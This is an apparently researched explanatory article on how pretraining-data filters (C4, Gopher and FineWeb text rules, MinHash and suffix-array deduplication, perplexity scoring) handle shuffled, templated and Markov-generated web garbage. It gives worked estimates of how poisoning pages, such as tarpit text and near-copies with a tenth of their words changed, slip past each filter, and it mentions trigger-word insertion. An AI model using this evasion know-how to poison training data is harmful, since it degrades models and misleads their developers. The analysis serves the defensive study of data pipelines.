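Penedo and colleagues found their three extra rules by comparing a better version of a 2013 snapshot with a worse one, which contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted text. They computed over 50 statistics for both versions, chose 16 possible thresholds where the two differed, and trained models to test each one. The rule on line endings removed about 10% of the tokens, the rule on duplicated lines about 12%, and the rule on short lines about 4%.

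The C4 rule that deletes lines without terminal punctuation is one of the easiest text rules to satisfy. Of the C4 rules that Penedo and colleagues tested singly, it also gave the biggest improvement on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. They left it out of FineWeb only because it removed about 30% of all tokens. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a predecessor of Dolma 3, similarly reports that removing paragraphs without final punctuation worked better alone than either the full C4 set or the full Gopher set. The best combination was this filter plus all the Gopher rules.

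### Seven pages put through the filters

The results below are for seven hypothetical pages of about 300 words, each laid out in six paragraphs and filled with one of the seven kinds of garbage, in the same form as the short museum examples. The copied page and the template page contain normal prose with full stops, while the other English pages have no full stops. The text-rule results come from applying the published thresholds by hand, and the language results are expectations based on fastText's design.

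| Kind | English at 0.65? | Which rule fires? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Yes | None |
| Template pages | Yes | None |
| Random characters | Probably not | Stop words, line endings |
| Shuffled real words | Yes | Line endings |
| Markov text | Yes | Line endings |
| Wrong language or script | No | Stop words |
| Keyword and link spam | Probably | Stop words, line endings |

Copies and template pages get through because every test looks at one page at a time.

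The word-length rule doesn't catch the random characters, because the five strings in the example average 4.0 letters, close to the average of 4.25 in the museum sentence. The stop-word rule is much more reliable. If a 500-word page were made of random strings of three to eight letters, with every length equally common, the chance of it containing two of Gopher's eight words would be about 1 in 20,000. Someone could get such a page past this rule by adding a few real words, but it would still have to pass the language classifier.

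The rules catch shuffled text only when too few paragraphs end with a full stop. If full stops stay attached to their words when a program shuffles a page, some will end up at the end of a paragraph by chance. With sentences of 12 words, about one word in 12 has a full stop, so about 40% of six-paragraph pages will have at least one paragraph that ends with one. One is enough to exceed FineWeb's 12% threshold, and the page passes. If the program shuffles words only within each sentence and leaves the punctuation in place, every paragraph ends correctly and no rule catches the page.

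Many Markov generators treat "three." as a different word from "three", so their output ends sentences about as often as the source text does. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one tarpit format, most pages passed FineWeb's filters with final punctuation and most failed without it. Repetition rules can catch a generator that has a very small source text. In "The museum opens at lunch until nine and the café opens at", the pair "opens at" fills 16 of 58 characters, or 28%, which is over Gopher's 20% limit for word pairs. A generator trained on a whole novel has so many pairs to choose from that none comes near that limit.

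The Russian page fails twice, which is the correct result for an English dataset. The keyword page fails because "museum tickets cheap museum hours café near me" contains none of the eight stop words. If each search phrase is on its own line, the page also fails the rule on short lines. However, much search spam puts its keywords into sentences, such as "Buy the cheapest museum tickets and find out when to visit", and passes. Text extractors often discard link lists as navigation menus before the rules run.

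### Why stricter thresholds would not help much

All these rules set limits on counts. Shuffling a text doesn't change its word counts, a Markov generator roughly reproduces them, and a template changes only a few. Garbage made from good text therefore has nearly the same counts as good text, so no threshold on them can separate the two. For example, requiring five stop words instead of two would remove more short, useful pages but hardly any shuffled ones.

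The rules also don't conflict, so garbage can pass all of them. For example, a page of shuffled sentences with full stops passes because the text it was made from passed them too.

The limits are also easy to find. The Gopher and C4 thresholds have been public for years, and FineWeb's builders released their code. NVIDIA lists many of the same defaults in the documentation for NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data, including the average word length of 3 to 10 characters. According to the documentation, the test for common English words counts only lower-case forms in order to remove pages with too many capitals. A few details are missing from older papers. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that RefinedWeb's rule against lines "mainly" in capitals has no stated threshold, although a garbage maker can avoid capitals without knowing the exact figure.

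Developers still use these rules, with small changes. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a German-first model for mobile phones, describes filters inspired by C4 and Gopher, with translated keywords and adjusted word lengths. Such rules remain useful because most junk on the web comes from people who aren't trying to get past them. Menus and error messages, for example, usually don't contain six complete sentences.

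### What the rules wrongly remove

A museum's web page may list only its opening hours. It could easily have fewer than 50 words, most of its lines would be under 30 characters, and hardly any would end in a full stop. The page is accurate and carefully written, but it would break more rules than the shuffled page. Poems, recipes and lists of results have similar problems.

*AboutMe* (2024) measured how often the Gopher rules removed real pages from websites whose owners describe themselves. The length and repetition rules removed the most, while the symbol rule affected only 0.135% of pages. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) concluded in *FinerWeb-10BT* that such rules "often miss low-quality text or mistakenly remove valuable content". They proposed using a language model to judge text line by line, which at least lets a filter remove a page's bad lines and keep the rest.

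Some of C4's rules disproportionately remove text on particular subjects. Its ban on curly brackets removes stray website code, but also every programming lesson that shows an example in C or Java. Its ban on obscene words removes a whole page for a single match. The Gopher and RefinedWeb teams avoided such word lists because these lists remove too much harmless text associated with minority groups. The German pipeline in *From Data to Device* instead limits obscene words to 0.5% of the text, so a single swear word doesn't remove a long article.

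English thresholds can also be wrong for other languages. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) raises the upper limit on average word length from 10 to 13 characters for German and Czech, and lowers the minimum to 2 for Czech. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a program has to split the text into words before it can measure their length. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai dataset, identifies word length as the only common Gopher rule that needed closer study and treats the others as usable without changes.

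*FineWeb2* takes a more systematic approach, using 207 trained models to compare ways of adapting the thresholds in nine languages. For FineWeb's own three rules, the best method sets each threshold to remove 10% of a reference collection, normally Wikipedia in the same language. The resulting models did better on benchmarks, but each of these rules, by design, rejects a tenth of a collection that most people would call good.

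In the worst case on record of filters discarding good text, Zhang and colleagues put 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation from seven open-source projects through FineWeb's pipeline, and 0.3% survived. The requirement that 80% of words contain a letter caused much of the loss, probably because the software counts brackets, numbers and operators as words. C4's pipeline, which lacks that rule, kept 55.3% of the same documents.

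## Does deduplication remove garbage published in thousands of copies?

The text rules let copied pages and template pages through because they test one page at a time. Deduplication compares pages with each other, so it can catch well-written text published 10,000 times. Developers mostly use it to save computing time and to stop models from reproducing their training data. Ordinary websites also contain a lot of duplicated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found the same 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, even though its builders had already removed repeated passages.

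### Exact deduplication

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always give the same number. A program computes one hash per document and drops every document whose hash it has already stored, so it keeps only one of 10,000 identical pages. A single extra comma changes the hash, so the program fails to remove copies of a page that differ only in the date they print.

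Some pipelines hash smaller units. Penedo and colleagues report that the web corpus OSCAR hashes lines and CC-100 hashes paragraphs. This removes a cookie notice that appears on thousands of otherwise different pages, but it can leave gaps in good pages.

Storing billions of hashes takes a lot of memory. A Bloom filter saves memory by storing only a row of m bits, all zero at first. To add a document, k hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to one. To check a new document, it looks up the k positions for that document. If any bit is still zero, the document is new. If all are one, the document is probably a repeat, but other documents may have set those bits by chance. After n documents, the probability of such a false alarm is about

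(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A Bloom filter with ten bits per document and seven hash functions wrongly identifies 0.8% of new documents as duplicates. The rate rises once the filter holds more documents than its builder planned for, so a large amount of unique garbage could make it discard more good pages. A developer can prevent this by choosing a filter large enough for every document that will be added.

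Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find repeated passages inside documents that differ elsewhere. They joined all documents into one long sequence and sorted every position in it by the text that starts there. For the word "banana" the sorted list is *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. Texts with the same beginning end up next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours. Here the neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

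"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" describes removing repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. Such passages contained 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to FineWeb, because document-level deduplication can miss a repeated passage that makes up only a small part of a page. They kept the first occurrence of each passage and deleted later ones. To make the job manageable, they searched each snapshot in separate parts, so copies in different parts remained.

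### How MinHash finds pages that are almost the same

Fuzzy deduplication usually uses MinHash, which compares pages by their shingles, or short overlapping sequences of words. The sentence "The museum opens at nine and the café serves lunch until three" has eight five-word shingles, from "The museum opens at nine" to "café serves lunch until three".

The similarity of two pages, s, is their Jaccard index: the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across the two pages. If "four" replaces "three" in the museum sentence, only the last shingle changes. The two versions share seven of nine shingles, so s is 0.78. If "kiosk" replaces "café", five shingles change and s drops to 3/13, or 0.23. The effect of changing one word therefore depends on its position.

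Comparing every pair of pages this way would take far too long. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, needed five days to compare all pairs among just three million documents, even with compact summaries instead of full shingle sets. MinHash pipelines avoid most of these comparisons in three steps:

1. A hash function gives every shingle on a page a number, and the program keeps only the smallest. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions, so each page gets a signature of 112 numbers.
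2. The program divides the signature into bands. FineWeb uses 14 bands of eight numbers.
3. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. Sorting pages by band brings these matches together without comparing every pair.

Two pages have the same smallest number for a given hash function with probability s. Each shingle that occurs on either page is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two minima agree exactly when the shingle that gets it is on both pages, and s is the fraction of all these shingles that are on both.

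All eight numbers in a band therefore agree with probability s^8, and the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^8. All 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14. For b bands of r numbers each, the probability of a match is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers, and so did RefinedWeb. The table shows what the formula gives for both settings.

| Similarity s | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
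|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's setting separates similar from dissimilar pages more sharply but needs 9,000 numbers per page. Penedo and colleagues accepted more errors near the threshold to save computing time and storage.

In the test by Bore and colleagues, a standard MinHash pipeline found 92% of the near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.7, and took two hours instead of five days. Missing 8% hardly matters for 10,000 identical pages, which have identical signatures and so always match.

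### One changed word in ten

Template pages are harder to deduplicate. The example "The library opens at ten and the kiosk serves lunch until four" differs from the original museum sentence in four of 12 words, and the two share no five-word shingle. MinHash could not match a page changed this heavily with its original.

Even lighter changes make copies harder for deduplication to catch. Suppose someone publishes many copies of a long page, each with a random tenth of its words replaced by random words. The figures that follow are calculated from FineWeb's settings, not measured.

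If each word independently has a 90% chance of surviving in a copy, a five-word shingle survives with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59. A copy of a page with n shingles then shares 0.59n of them with the original, and the two pages have 2n − 0.59n = 1.41n distinct shingles in total. Their similarity is 0.59/1.41, or about 0.42, and FineWeb's deduplication matches them 1.3% of the time. Two copies share only the shingles that survived in both, a fraction of 0.9^10, or 0.35. Their similarity is 0.35/1.65, or about 0.21, and the probability of a match is about 1 in 18,000.

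Publishing so many copies seems to help deduplication remove them. Among 100,000 copies, each page matches 5.5 others on average. FineWeb merges chains of matches, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster. It then keeps one random page from each cluster. If every pair matched independently, chains would join more than 99% of the copies into one cluster, and only about 400 of the 100,000 would remain.

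But matches are not independent, and assuming that they are makes deduplication look much better than it is. A band matches only if both pages have the same eight smallest numbers, and each number comes from one shingle. A shingle that contains a random replacement word almost certainly occurs on no other page, so a copy can match something only if all eight shingles in one of its bands are unchanged. Eight shingles usually contain 40 different words, so the probability of this is 0.9^40, or 1.5%, for a given band, and about 19% for at least one of the 14 bands. Roughly four out of five copies therefore survive, however many the attacker publishes. The average is 5.5 matches because a few pages have very many, while a large majority have none.

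| Words changed | Similarity to the original | Match with the original | Match between two copies | Most copies that can match anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 97% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.63 | 30% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.42 | 1.3% | 0.006% | 19% |

Deduplication works better on large numbers of copies when only a few words differ between them. With one word in 20 changed, two copies match only 1.5% of the time, but among many thousands of copies, most pages match at least one other and join a cluster.

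Large numbers of pages also help deduplication when the replacement words come from short lists, as in most real templates. A 100-word page with four widely spaced slots and ten possible words for each has only 10,000 versions, so a million pages would contain about 100 identical copies of each version. Two versions that differ in one slot share 91 of 101 shingles, and FineWeb's deduplication matches them more than 99.9% of the time. Chains of these matches connect all 10,000 versions, so only one page remains.

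Lee and colleagues found templated spam in C4. One page advertises flights from Halifax to Basel, and another uses almost the same words for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. The printed passages have a word-level similarity of only about 0.3, so a direct match is almost impossible even with 450 bands. Other versions of the page, perhaps with only the month or one city changed, presumably linked them into one cluster. The largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 documents, and 280 clusters had more than 5,000.

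Suffix-array deduplication removes little of the text when each copy has been randomly changed. If one word in ten is replaced, only about 9% of the text lies in unchanged stretches of 37 words or more, roughly the 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues require.

A developer could make MinHash match pages that are less similar, but ordinary pages also share a lot of text, such as licences and product descriptions. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a related problem with SimHash, a method that gives similar texts fingerprints differing in only a few bits. SimHash wrongly matched long documents because they tend to contain many of the same word sequences. The project therefore stopped using it to delete documents of more than 6,000 characters and searched those for long shared passages instead.

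### Why FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately

Deduplication finds only copies that the developer compares. FineWeb compares pages only within each Common Crawl snapshot, so a garbage page that stays online can enter the dataset again from the next snapshot. In principle, it could enter 96 times, once per snapshot. An attacker who publishes 10,000 identical pages for a year still gets only one copy per snapshot into the dataset.

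Penedo and colleagues first tried to deduplicate all 96 snapshots together. They started with the newest and worked backwards, removing any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left four trillion tokens overall. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens was hardly better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

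To find out why, the FineWeb team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived global deduplication. They trained another on text from the same snapshot that global deduplication had removed, which contained about 460 billion tokens, or 171 billion after deduplication within the snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text included adverts and keyword lists, and the team later compared it with a better version of the data to develop FineWeb's three extra rules.

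A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many snapshots. The global run worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest and kept only the newest copy of each page, so the older snapshots lost their good pages and kept text that never appeared again, much of it junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb.

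Penedo and colleagues also tried milder global methods on those 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one page per URL removed 71.5%, and keeping one copy of each line removed 77.8%. Both methods produced worse models, as did two other line-based variants.

These experiments may underestimate the harm done by repetition. Penedo and colleagues simulated a dataset of 100 identical snapshots and showed that a small random sample contains few repeats, even though every document occurs 100 times in the full dataset. A sample of 350 billion tokens would contain many documents several times, but training on all 20 trillion tokens would use every document 100 times.

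Other developers have had better results deduplicating across more than one snapshot. *FLUX* reports an average benchmark score of 48.53 for a pipeline that deduplicates across two snapshots, compared with 48.05 for FineWeb. The difference is small, and the two pipelines also use different filters. Deduplicating across two snapshots is also much less likely to remove most of the good pages from old crawls than deduplicating across 96.

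Deduplicating a dataset in separate parts can, in principle, leave more copies than deduplicating it as a whole. DCLM's builders divided their data into ten parts and deduplicated each separately, which alone would leave at most ten copies of an identical page. Zyphra, an AI company that looked for duplicates across several open datasets, found a cluster of nearly a million low-quality pages in DCLM, apparently from adverts. Most of these pages therefore probably differed enough to escape DCLM's method.

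### When developers give extra weight to copied pages

Some pipelines deduplicate globally and then repeat pages according to how many copies they found. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) deduplicated 99 snapshots together with 14 curated collections, then repeated documents to build a corpus of over 15 trillion tokens. *FineWeb2* gives the weights *TxT360* used.

| Copies found | Times the document appears in training |
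|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 5 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

This assumes that people copy good text and that good pages last, but garbage can also last. A Markov page that stays online unchanged and appears in 30 snapshots would count five times, while one that disappears after a single crawl would count once. By comparison, 1,001 copies of a page would count only ten times. An attacker therefore gains more by leaving many different pages online for years than by publishing the same page thousands of times.

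FineWeb2 objects that these weights favour the most heavily copied documents, which it reports are generally of lower quality. In most of the languages checked, its text filters rejected an above-average share of both pages that occurred only once and pages from the largest clusters of duplicates. Pages with a moderate number of copies had the lowest rejection rates.

They based their weights on this pattern. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of ten, sizes with above-average rejection rates get a weight of one, and the rest get weights in between. This weighting improved the models and removes the advantage of publishing a page a million times. However, it measures quality with the same text rules, which template pages with good prose pass. Garbage in moderately sized clusters could gain extra weight if enough genuine pages in clusters of that size pass the rules.

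### How much near-copies count in training

Deduplication reduces how much training text a model reproduces. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. After one pass over the original C4, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in passages copied from the training data. Deduplicating C4 with either fuzzy matching or the suffix array lowered this to between 0.1% and 0.2%. Predictions on other text did not get worse overall, and sometimes improved, although the models were trained on less text.

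In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much the near-copies that deduplication misses contribute to memorisation. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and added each one, along with altered versions, to the training data of existing models. Then they tested how well each model's predictions distinguished the passages it had trained on from similar ones it had not. They repeated the experiment with exact copies, which let them express the effect of one altered version as a fraction of the effect of one exact copy.

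| Alteration | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore contribute more to memorisation than one exact copy, but FineWeb's deduplication would almost never match pages altered that much. Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which badly distorts the text, still contributed 0.43 times as much as an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases.

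An earlier experiment produced a similar result with smaller changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put ten versions of each test passage into books used to further train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The detection score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 for ten versions with four tokens replaced, and 0.59 for a single copy, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

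Near-copies are common in real datasets. SlimPajama's deduplication removed documents whose similarity exceeded 0.8, using shingles of length 13, and cut the data by almost half. At that length, changing one word in 50 lowers the expected similarity to about 0.62, well below the cutoff. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times and searched a twentieth of the dataset for altered versions. They estimated by extrapolation that each passage had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits. One source was a series of templated Wikipedia articles about French communes.

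Shilov and colleagues found that if developers also removed exact matches of 50 tokens, each passage would still have about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. They chose these passages because they were repeated often, so the numbers do not show how many near-copies a typical passage has.

A model can sometimes reproduce a text even after every copy has been removed from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of texts that models still completed after researchers had removed overlapping text from the training data. Many are predictable, such as a list of consecutive dates or an alphabet separated by hyphens. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with 1,000 memorised passages, many of them licences and other boilerplate.

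Memorising text such as a museum's opening hours wastes some of a model's training, but doesn't necessarily make the model worse at other tasks. The experiments show that repetition keeps much of its effect even when a tenth of the words are changed, but they don't measure how much template pages lower a model's general performance.

### Comparing pages by meaning

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead of shingles. A trained model converts each document into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and documents with similar meanings should get similar lists. The pipeline removes documents whose embeddings are closer together than a chosen threshold. This could catch paraphrases and the library version of the museum sentence, which shares no five-word shingle with the original.

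Removing pages with similar embeddings would put more good pages at risk. Twenty newspapers may write their own reports about the same election, and two histories of the Roman Empire may be very similar in meaning. A low similarity threshold for removal would discard independent accounts that contain different facts. Computing an embedding for every page also takes much more computation than hashing its shingles.

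The memorisation results give developers little reason to accept these drawbacks just to stop recitation, since paraphrases contributed much less to memorisation than copies with the same wording. However, Shilov and colleagues note that they further trained small existing models, so memorisation in larger models trained from scratch may depend more on meaning.

### Comparing new crawls with everything already collected

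Global deduplication used to require repeating most of the work whenever a new crawl arrived. Two systems from 2026 compare new documents with a stored record of earlier ones, so they would catch a garbage page that reappears in the next snapshot.

*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) stores the bands from MinHash signatures as sorted lists on disk and looks up each new document's bands in the existing lists. With 16 bands, the lists take up 128 bytes per document, or about 3.8 terabytes for 30 billion documents. Building and searching the index for a billion documents took 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the signatures. Yang and colleagues report using the system on more than 30 billion documents in production.

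Within each group of documents that share a band, PUFFER keeps the one that comes first in a fixed order. It does not merge chains of matching documents into clusters, because common boilerplate would make some clusters enormous. Suppose document A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. If B comes last in the order, PUFFER keeps both A and C, whereas FineWeb would keep only one of the three. PUFFER could therefore keep more pages than FineWeb from a large family built on the same template.

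FOLD builds a graph that links each document to those most similar to it. To check a new document, it follows these links towards the closest matches and compares the new document with a small group of them. With 30 million documents, it found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that a standard MinHash pipeline found, and processed documents up to eight times as fast.

That is still far below the size of a Common Crawl snapshot, and FOLD may run out of memory before reaching it. FOLD's code was not yet public, so Yang and colleagues tested a stand-in, which exceeded their memory limit of 900 gibibytes after 449 million documents. They had built a competing system and did not test FOLD itself, so FOLD may do better.

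Even when comparison is fast, developers may have reason not to compare everything. Both systems keep the stored copy of a page and discard the new one, so garbage that stays online unchanged enters only once. But later crawls also lose every good page that an earlier crawl already supplied. FineWeb's global run went from newest to oldest and stripped the oldest snapshots of their good pages. With these two systems, the newest crawls would lose theirs and keep only pages not already in the index, including freshly generated garbage. Developers could give long-lived pages extra weight, but that would also benefit garbage that stays online.

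### Freshly generated text has few duplicates

Deduplication removes almost no freshly generated Markov text. For example, a generator trained on *Ulysses*, which has roughly 265,000 words, could write pages of 1,000 words. Even if every shingle came word for word from the novel, two pages would share only about four of the nearly 2,000 shingles they contain between them. Their similarity would be about 0.002, and the probability that FineWeb's deduplication would match them is far below one in a billion billion. A million such pages would probably not contain any matches.

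Suffix-array deduplication might delete an occasional long passage that the generator copied from the novel, and would delete more if the source text were very short.

Pages of newly generated random characters or newly shuffled real text also have hardly any shingles in common. Deduplication catches text in the wrong language only if somebody copied it. Keyword spam is easier to catch because spammers often fill one template from short lists of products and places. Deduplication would also work against garbage served from a limited stock of pages written in advance, as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth does, if the same pages appeared on many sites. Document-level matching would mostly miss garbage in the comments below otherwise different articles, because the articles make up most of the text.

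An embedding model might place Markov pages generated from the same novel close together, so semantic deduplication could catch pages that MinHash can't. These experiments didn't test this, and the similarity threshold would have to separate such pages from genuine texts on the same subject.

Deduplication even increases the share of fresh garbage, because it removes other pages. FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens before deduplication and 20 trillion after it. If 1% of the 36 trillion had been fresh Markov text and all of it had survived, it would have made up 1.8% of the remaining tokens. Global deduplication left four trillion tokens, so the same text would have made up 9% of them.

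## Can a perplexity filter recognise text that means nothing?

Newly generated Markov text passes rule-based filters because its word counts look normal, and it passes deduplication because no two pages share much wording. A perplexity filter tests how likely each word is, given the words before it.

### How to calculate perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, define the perplexity of a text with N tokens as

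PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1)))

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A perplexity of 42 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a random draw from 42 equally likely tokens.

The ten-word source from the explanation of Markov text, "the dog saw the cat and the cat saw me", is enough to build a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. In "the cat saw me", the three predictions have probabilities of 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/6, so the perplexity is the cube root of 6, or 1.82. The meaningless "the cat saw the dog saw me" has six predictions, with probabilities of 2/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1 and 1/2. Their product is 1/36, so the perplexity is the sixth root of 36, which is exactly the same as for the meaningful sentence.

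A perplexity filter can detect shuffled words. "Saw cat the me" contains three word pairs that never occur in the source, so its probability is zero and its perplexity is infinite. Real models avoid this by smoothing, which gives unseen sequences a small probability. If every unseen pair had a probability of 1%, this sentence would have a perplexity of 100.

### CCNet's three thirds

Perplexity filtering of web crawls goes back largely to *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a pipeline from Facebook AI. They trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages, using KenLM, a fast program for n-gram models. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the four before it by counting sequences in the training text. If a sequence of five tokens did not appear in that text, the model falls back on shorter ones.

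CCNet removes repeated paragraphs, identifies the language of the remaining text, scores its perplexity and splits each language into three equal parts: head (lowest), middle and tail. The boundaries differ by language because the models had very different amounts of training text. The English model had over 40 times as much as the Gujarati one.

Journalism and other well-written text mostly ended up in the head, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. Wenzek and colleagues also trained word vectors on each part of the English text and tested them on analogies. Accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail.

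If a builder recalculates the boundaries between thirds for each crawl, the third a page falls into depends on the rest of the crawl. A flood of random characters fills the tail and pushes ordinary text up into the middle, while a flood of very predictable text pushes good pages towards the tail.

### What the seven kinds of garbage would score

The table gives expected scores, based on how the two types of model work. The neural model is a small transformer that can use hundreds of earlier tokens.

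| Kind | 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia | Neural model with long context |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Normal | Normal |
| Template pages | Normal | Normal |
| Random characters | Very high | Very high |
| Shuffled real words | Very high | Very high |
| Markov text | Slightly raised | High |
| Wrong language or script | High | Depends on the tokeniser |
| Keyword and link spam | High | High, but very low if phrases repeat |

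A perplexity filter can miss copies and template pages because they consist of good prose and the filter, like the text rules, checks only one page at a time. Russian text can get a misleadingly low perplexity because a tokeniser built for English may split it into single letters, which are much easier to guess than whole words. Language identification normally removes Russian text earlier.

There is some indirect evidence that a perplexity filter can recognise shuffled words. *Mission* (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on disordered versions of English. Perplexity was highest when words were shuffled across the whole sentence, and it fell as the shuffling became more local. Those models had trained on disordered text, so a model trained on normal English should assign it even higher perplexity.

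Repetition lowers the perplexity that a neural model assigns to a page. Suppose a page repeats one 12-word sentence 25 times. If the first copy has a perplexity of 42 and the model predicts the later ones almost perfectly, at 1.05, the whole page scores about 1.2. A filter that removes only high scores would keep the page and rank it above any newspaper article. A 5-gram model is less affected because it predicts each token from only the previous four, so it can't use the earlier copies of the sentence. The repetition rules in most pipelines would catch such a page, and so would a filter that removes both very high and very low scores.

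A 5-gram model has difficulty detecting Markov text because the model and the text's generator work in almost the same way. Five tokens cover fewer than four English words on average, and a generator that looks back two words produces only three-word sequences that occur in its source, so nearly everything the model can check is genuine. Perplexity rises a little where two of these sequences meet in a way no writer has used, and probably rises more if the source is as unlike Wikipedia as *Ulysses* is.

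### What a longer context adds

Zhang and colleagues found a Nepenthes page in which the Red Sox play "against the Dutch" and are soon "outside of the population of Las Vegas". Each short phrase is plausible English. But a neural model's probabilities also depend on the earlier text, so a sudden jump from baseball to population figures lowers the probability of the words that follow, and such jumps occur every few words on a Markov page.

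Zhang and colleagues tested this with DistilGPT2, a small neural model. They generated Nepenthes pages from two sources and measured how many passed a perplexity filter, before and after removing the HTML.

| Source of the Markov text | Passed with HTML tags | Passed without tags |
|---|---|---|
| Public-domain books | 68.1% | 1.2% |
| Web text | 23.4% | 1.1% |

Tags are highly predictable, so they lower the average. Ordinary pipelines extract the text before they filter for quality, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Perplexity filtering is much more effective against well-punctuated Markov text from a large source than any text rule or deduplicator discussed so far. However, this result is for a neural model and doesn't show that CCNet's 5-gram models would do as well.

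The same filter does not catch fluent falsehoods, because a false statement in ordinary technical prose is easy to predict. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, and was also more predictable than FineWeb under two larger models.

Averaging over a page also hides short stretches of nonsense. One Poison Fountain document contained the scrambled phrase "serves success, your not your comfort", and the filter scored the document as clean. If a page has 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 42, replacing 20 of its tokens with others that have a perplexity of 5,000 raises the page's score only to about 46. Zhang and colleagues also tested film reviews into which attackers had inserted a rare trigger word. Acceptance fell by only 3.4 percentage points, all of it because of the perplexity filter.

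### The cost of scoring the web

KenLM runs on ordinary processors. Wenzek and colleagues processed a whole snapshot in about nine hours on 5,000 cores, or about 45,000 core-hours. The snapshot contained 532 billion English tokens and text in many other languages. Scoring the text with the language models took 13% of the processing time in the main step, or less than 6,000 core-hours, and splitting it into tokens took another 33%.

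Neural scoring needs graphics processors (GPUs), and *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) calls such approaches impractical for large web corpora. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), Seo, Kim and colleagues report that filtering six billion tokens by perplexity with a 137-million-parameter model took 216 GPU-hours. At that rate, filtering the 36 trillion tokens in FineWeb before deduplication would take 1.3 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 1,000 GPUs.

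That estimate is probably much too high for a well-optimised system, and the 216 hours may include training the scoring model, which a developer has to do only once. By a common rule of thumb, scoring takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and training takes six. Scoring 36 trillion tokens with a 137-million-parameter model would then take less than 0.2% of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. With an eight-billion-parameter scoring model, it would take about 9%. The computation required is therefore a good reason for a small research group to avoid neural scoring, but a weaker one for a company that trains very large models.

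Seo and colleagues propose filtering by token frequency instead of perplexity. Their method counts how often each token occurs in the whole corpus, then calculates the average log frequency and the spread of the frequencies for each page. It drops pages far from the median on either measure. This took 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU-hours for perplexity filtering, and the resulting models had a higher average score on 20 benchmarks than models trained on perplexity-filtered data.

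The frequency filter can miss the same kinds of bulk garbage as the text rules, since shuffled words and Markov text roughly keep the token frequencies of their source. The pages that Seo and colleagues found to be extreme only by perplexity had a normal mix of words and looked like sentences, but many meant nothing. The pages caught by the frequency filter were mostly foreign text, special characters and lists of nouns.

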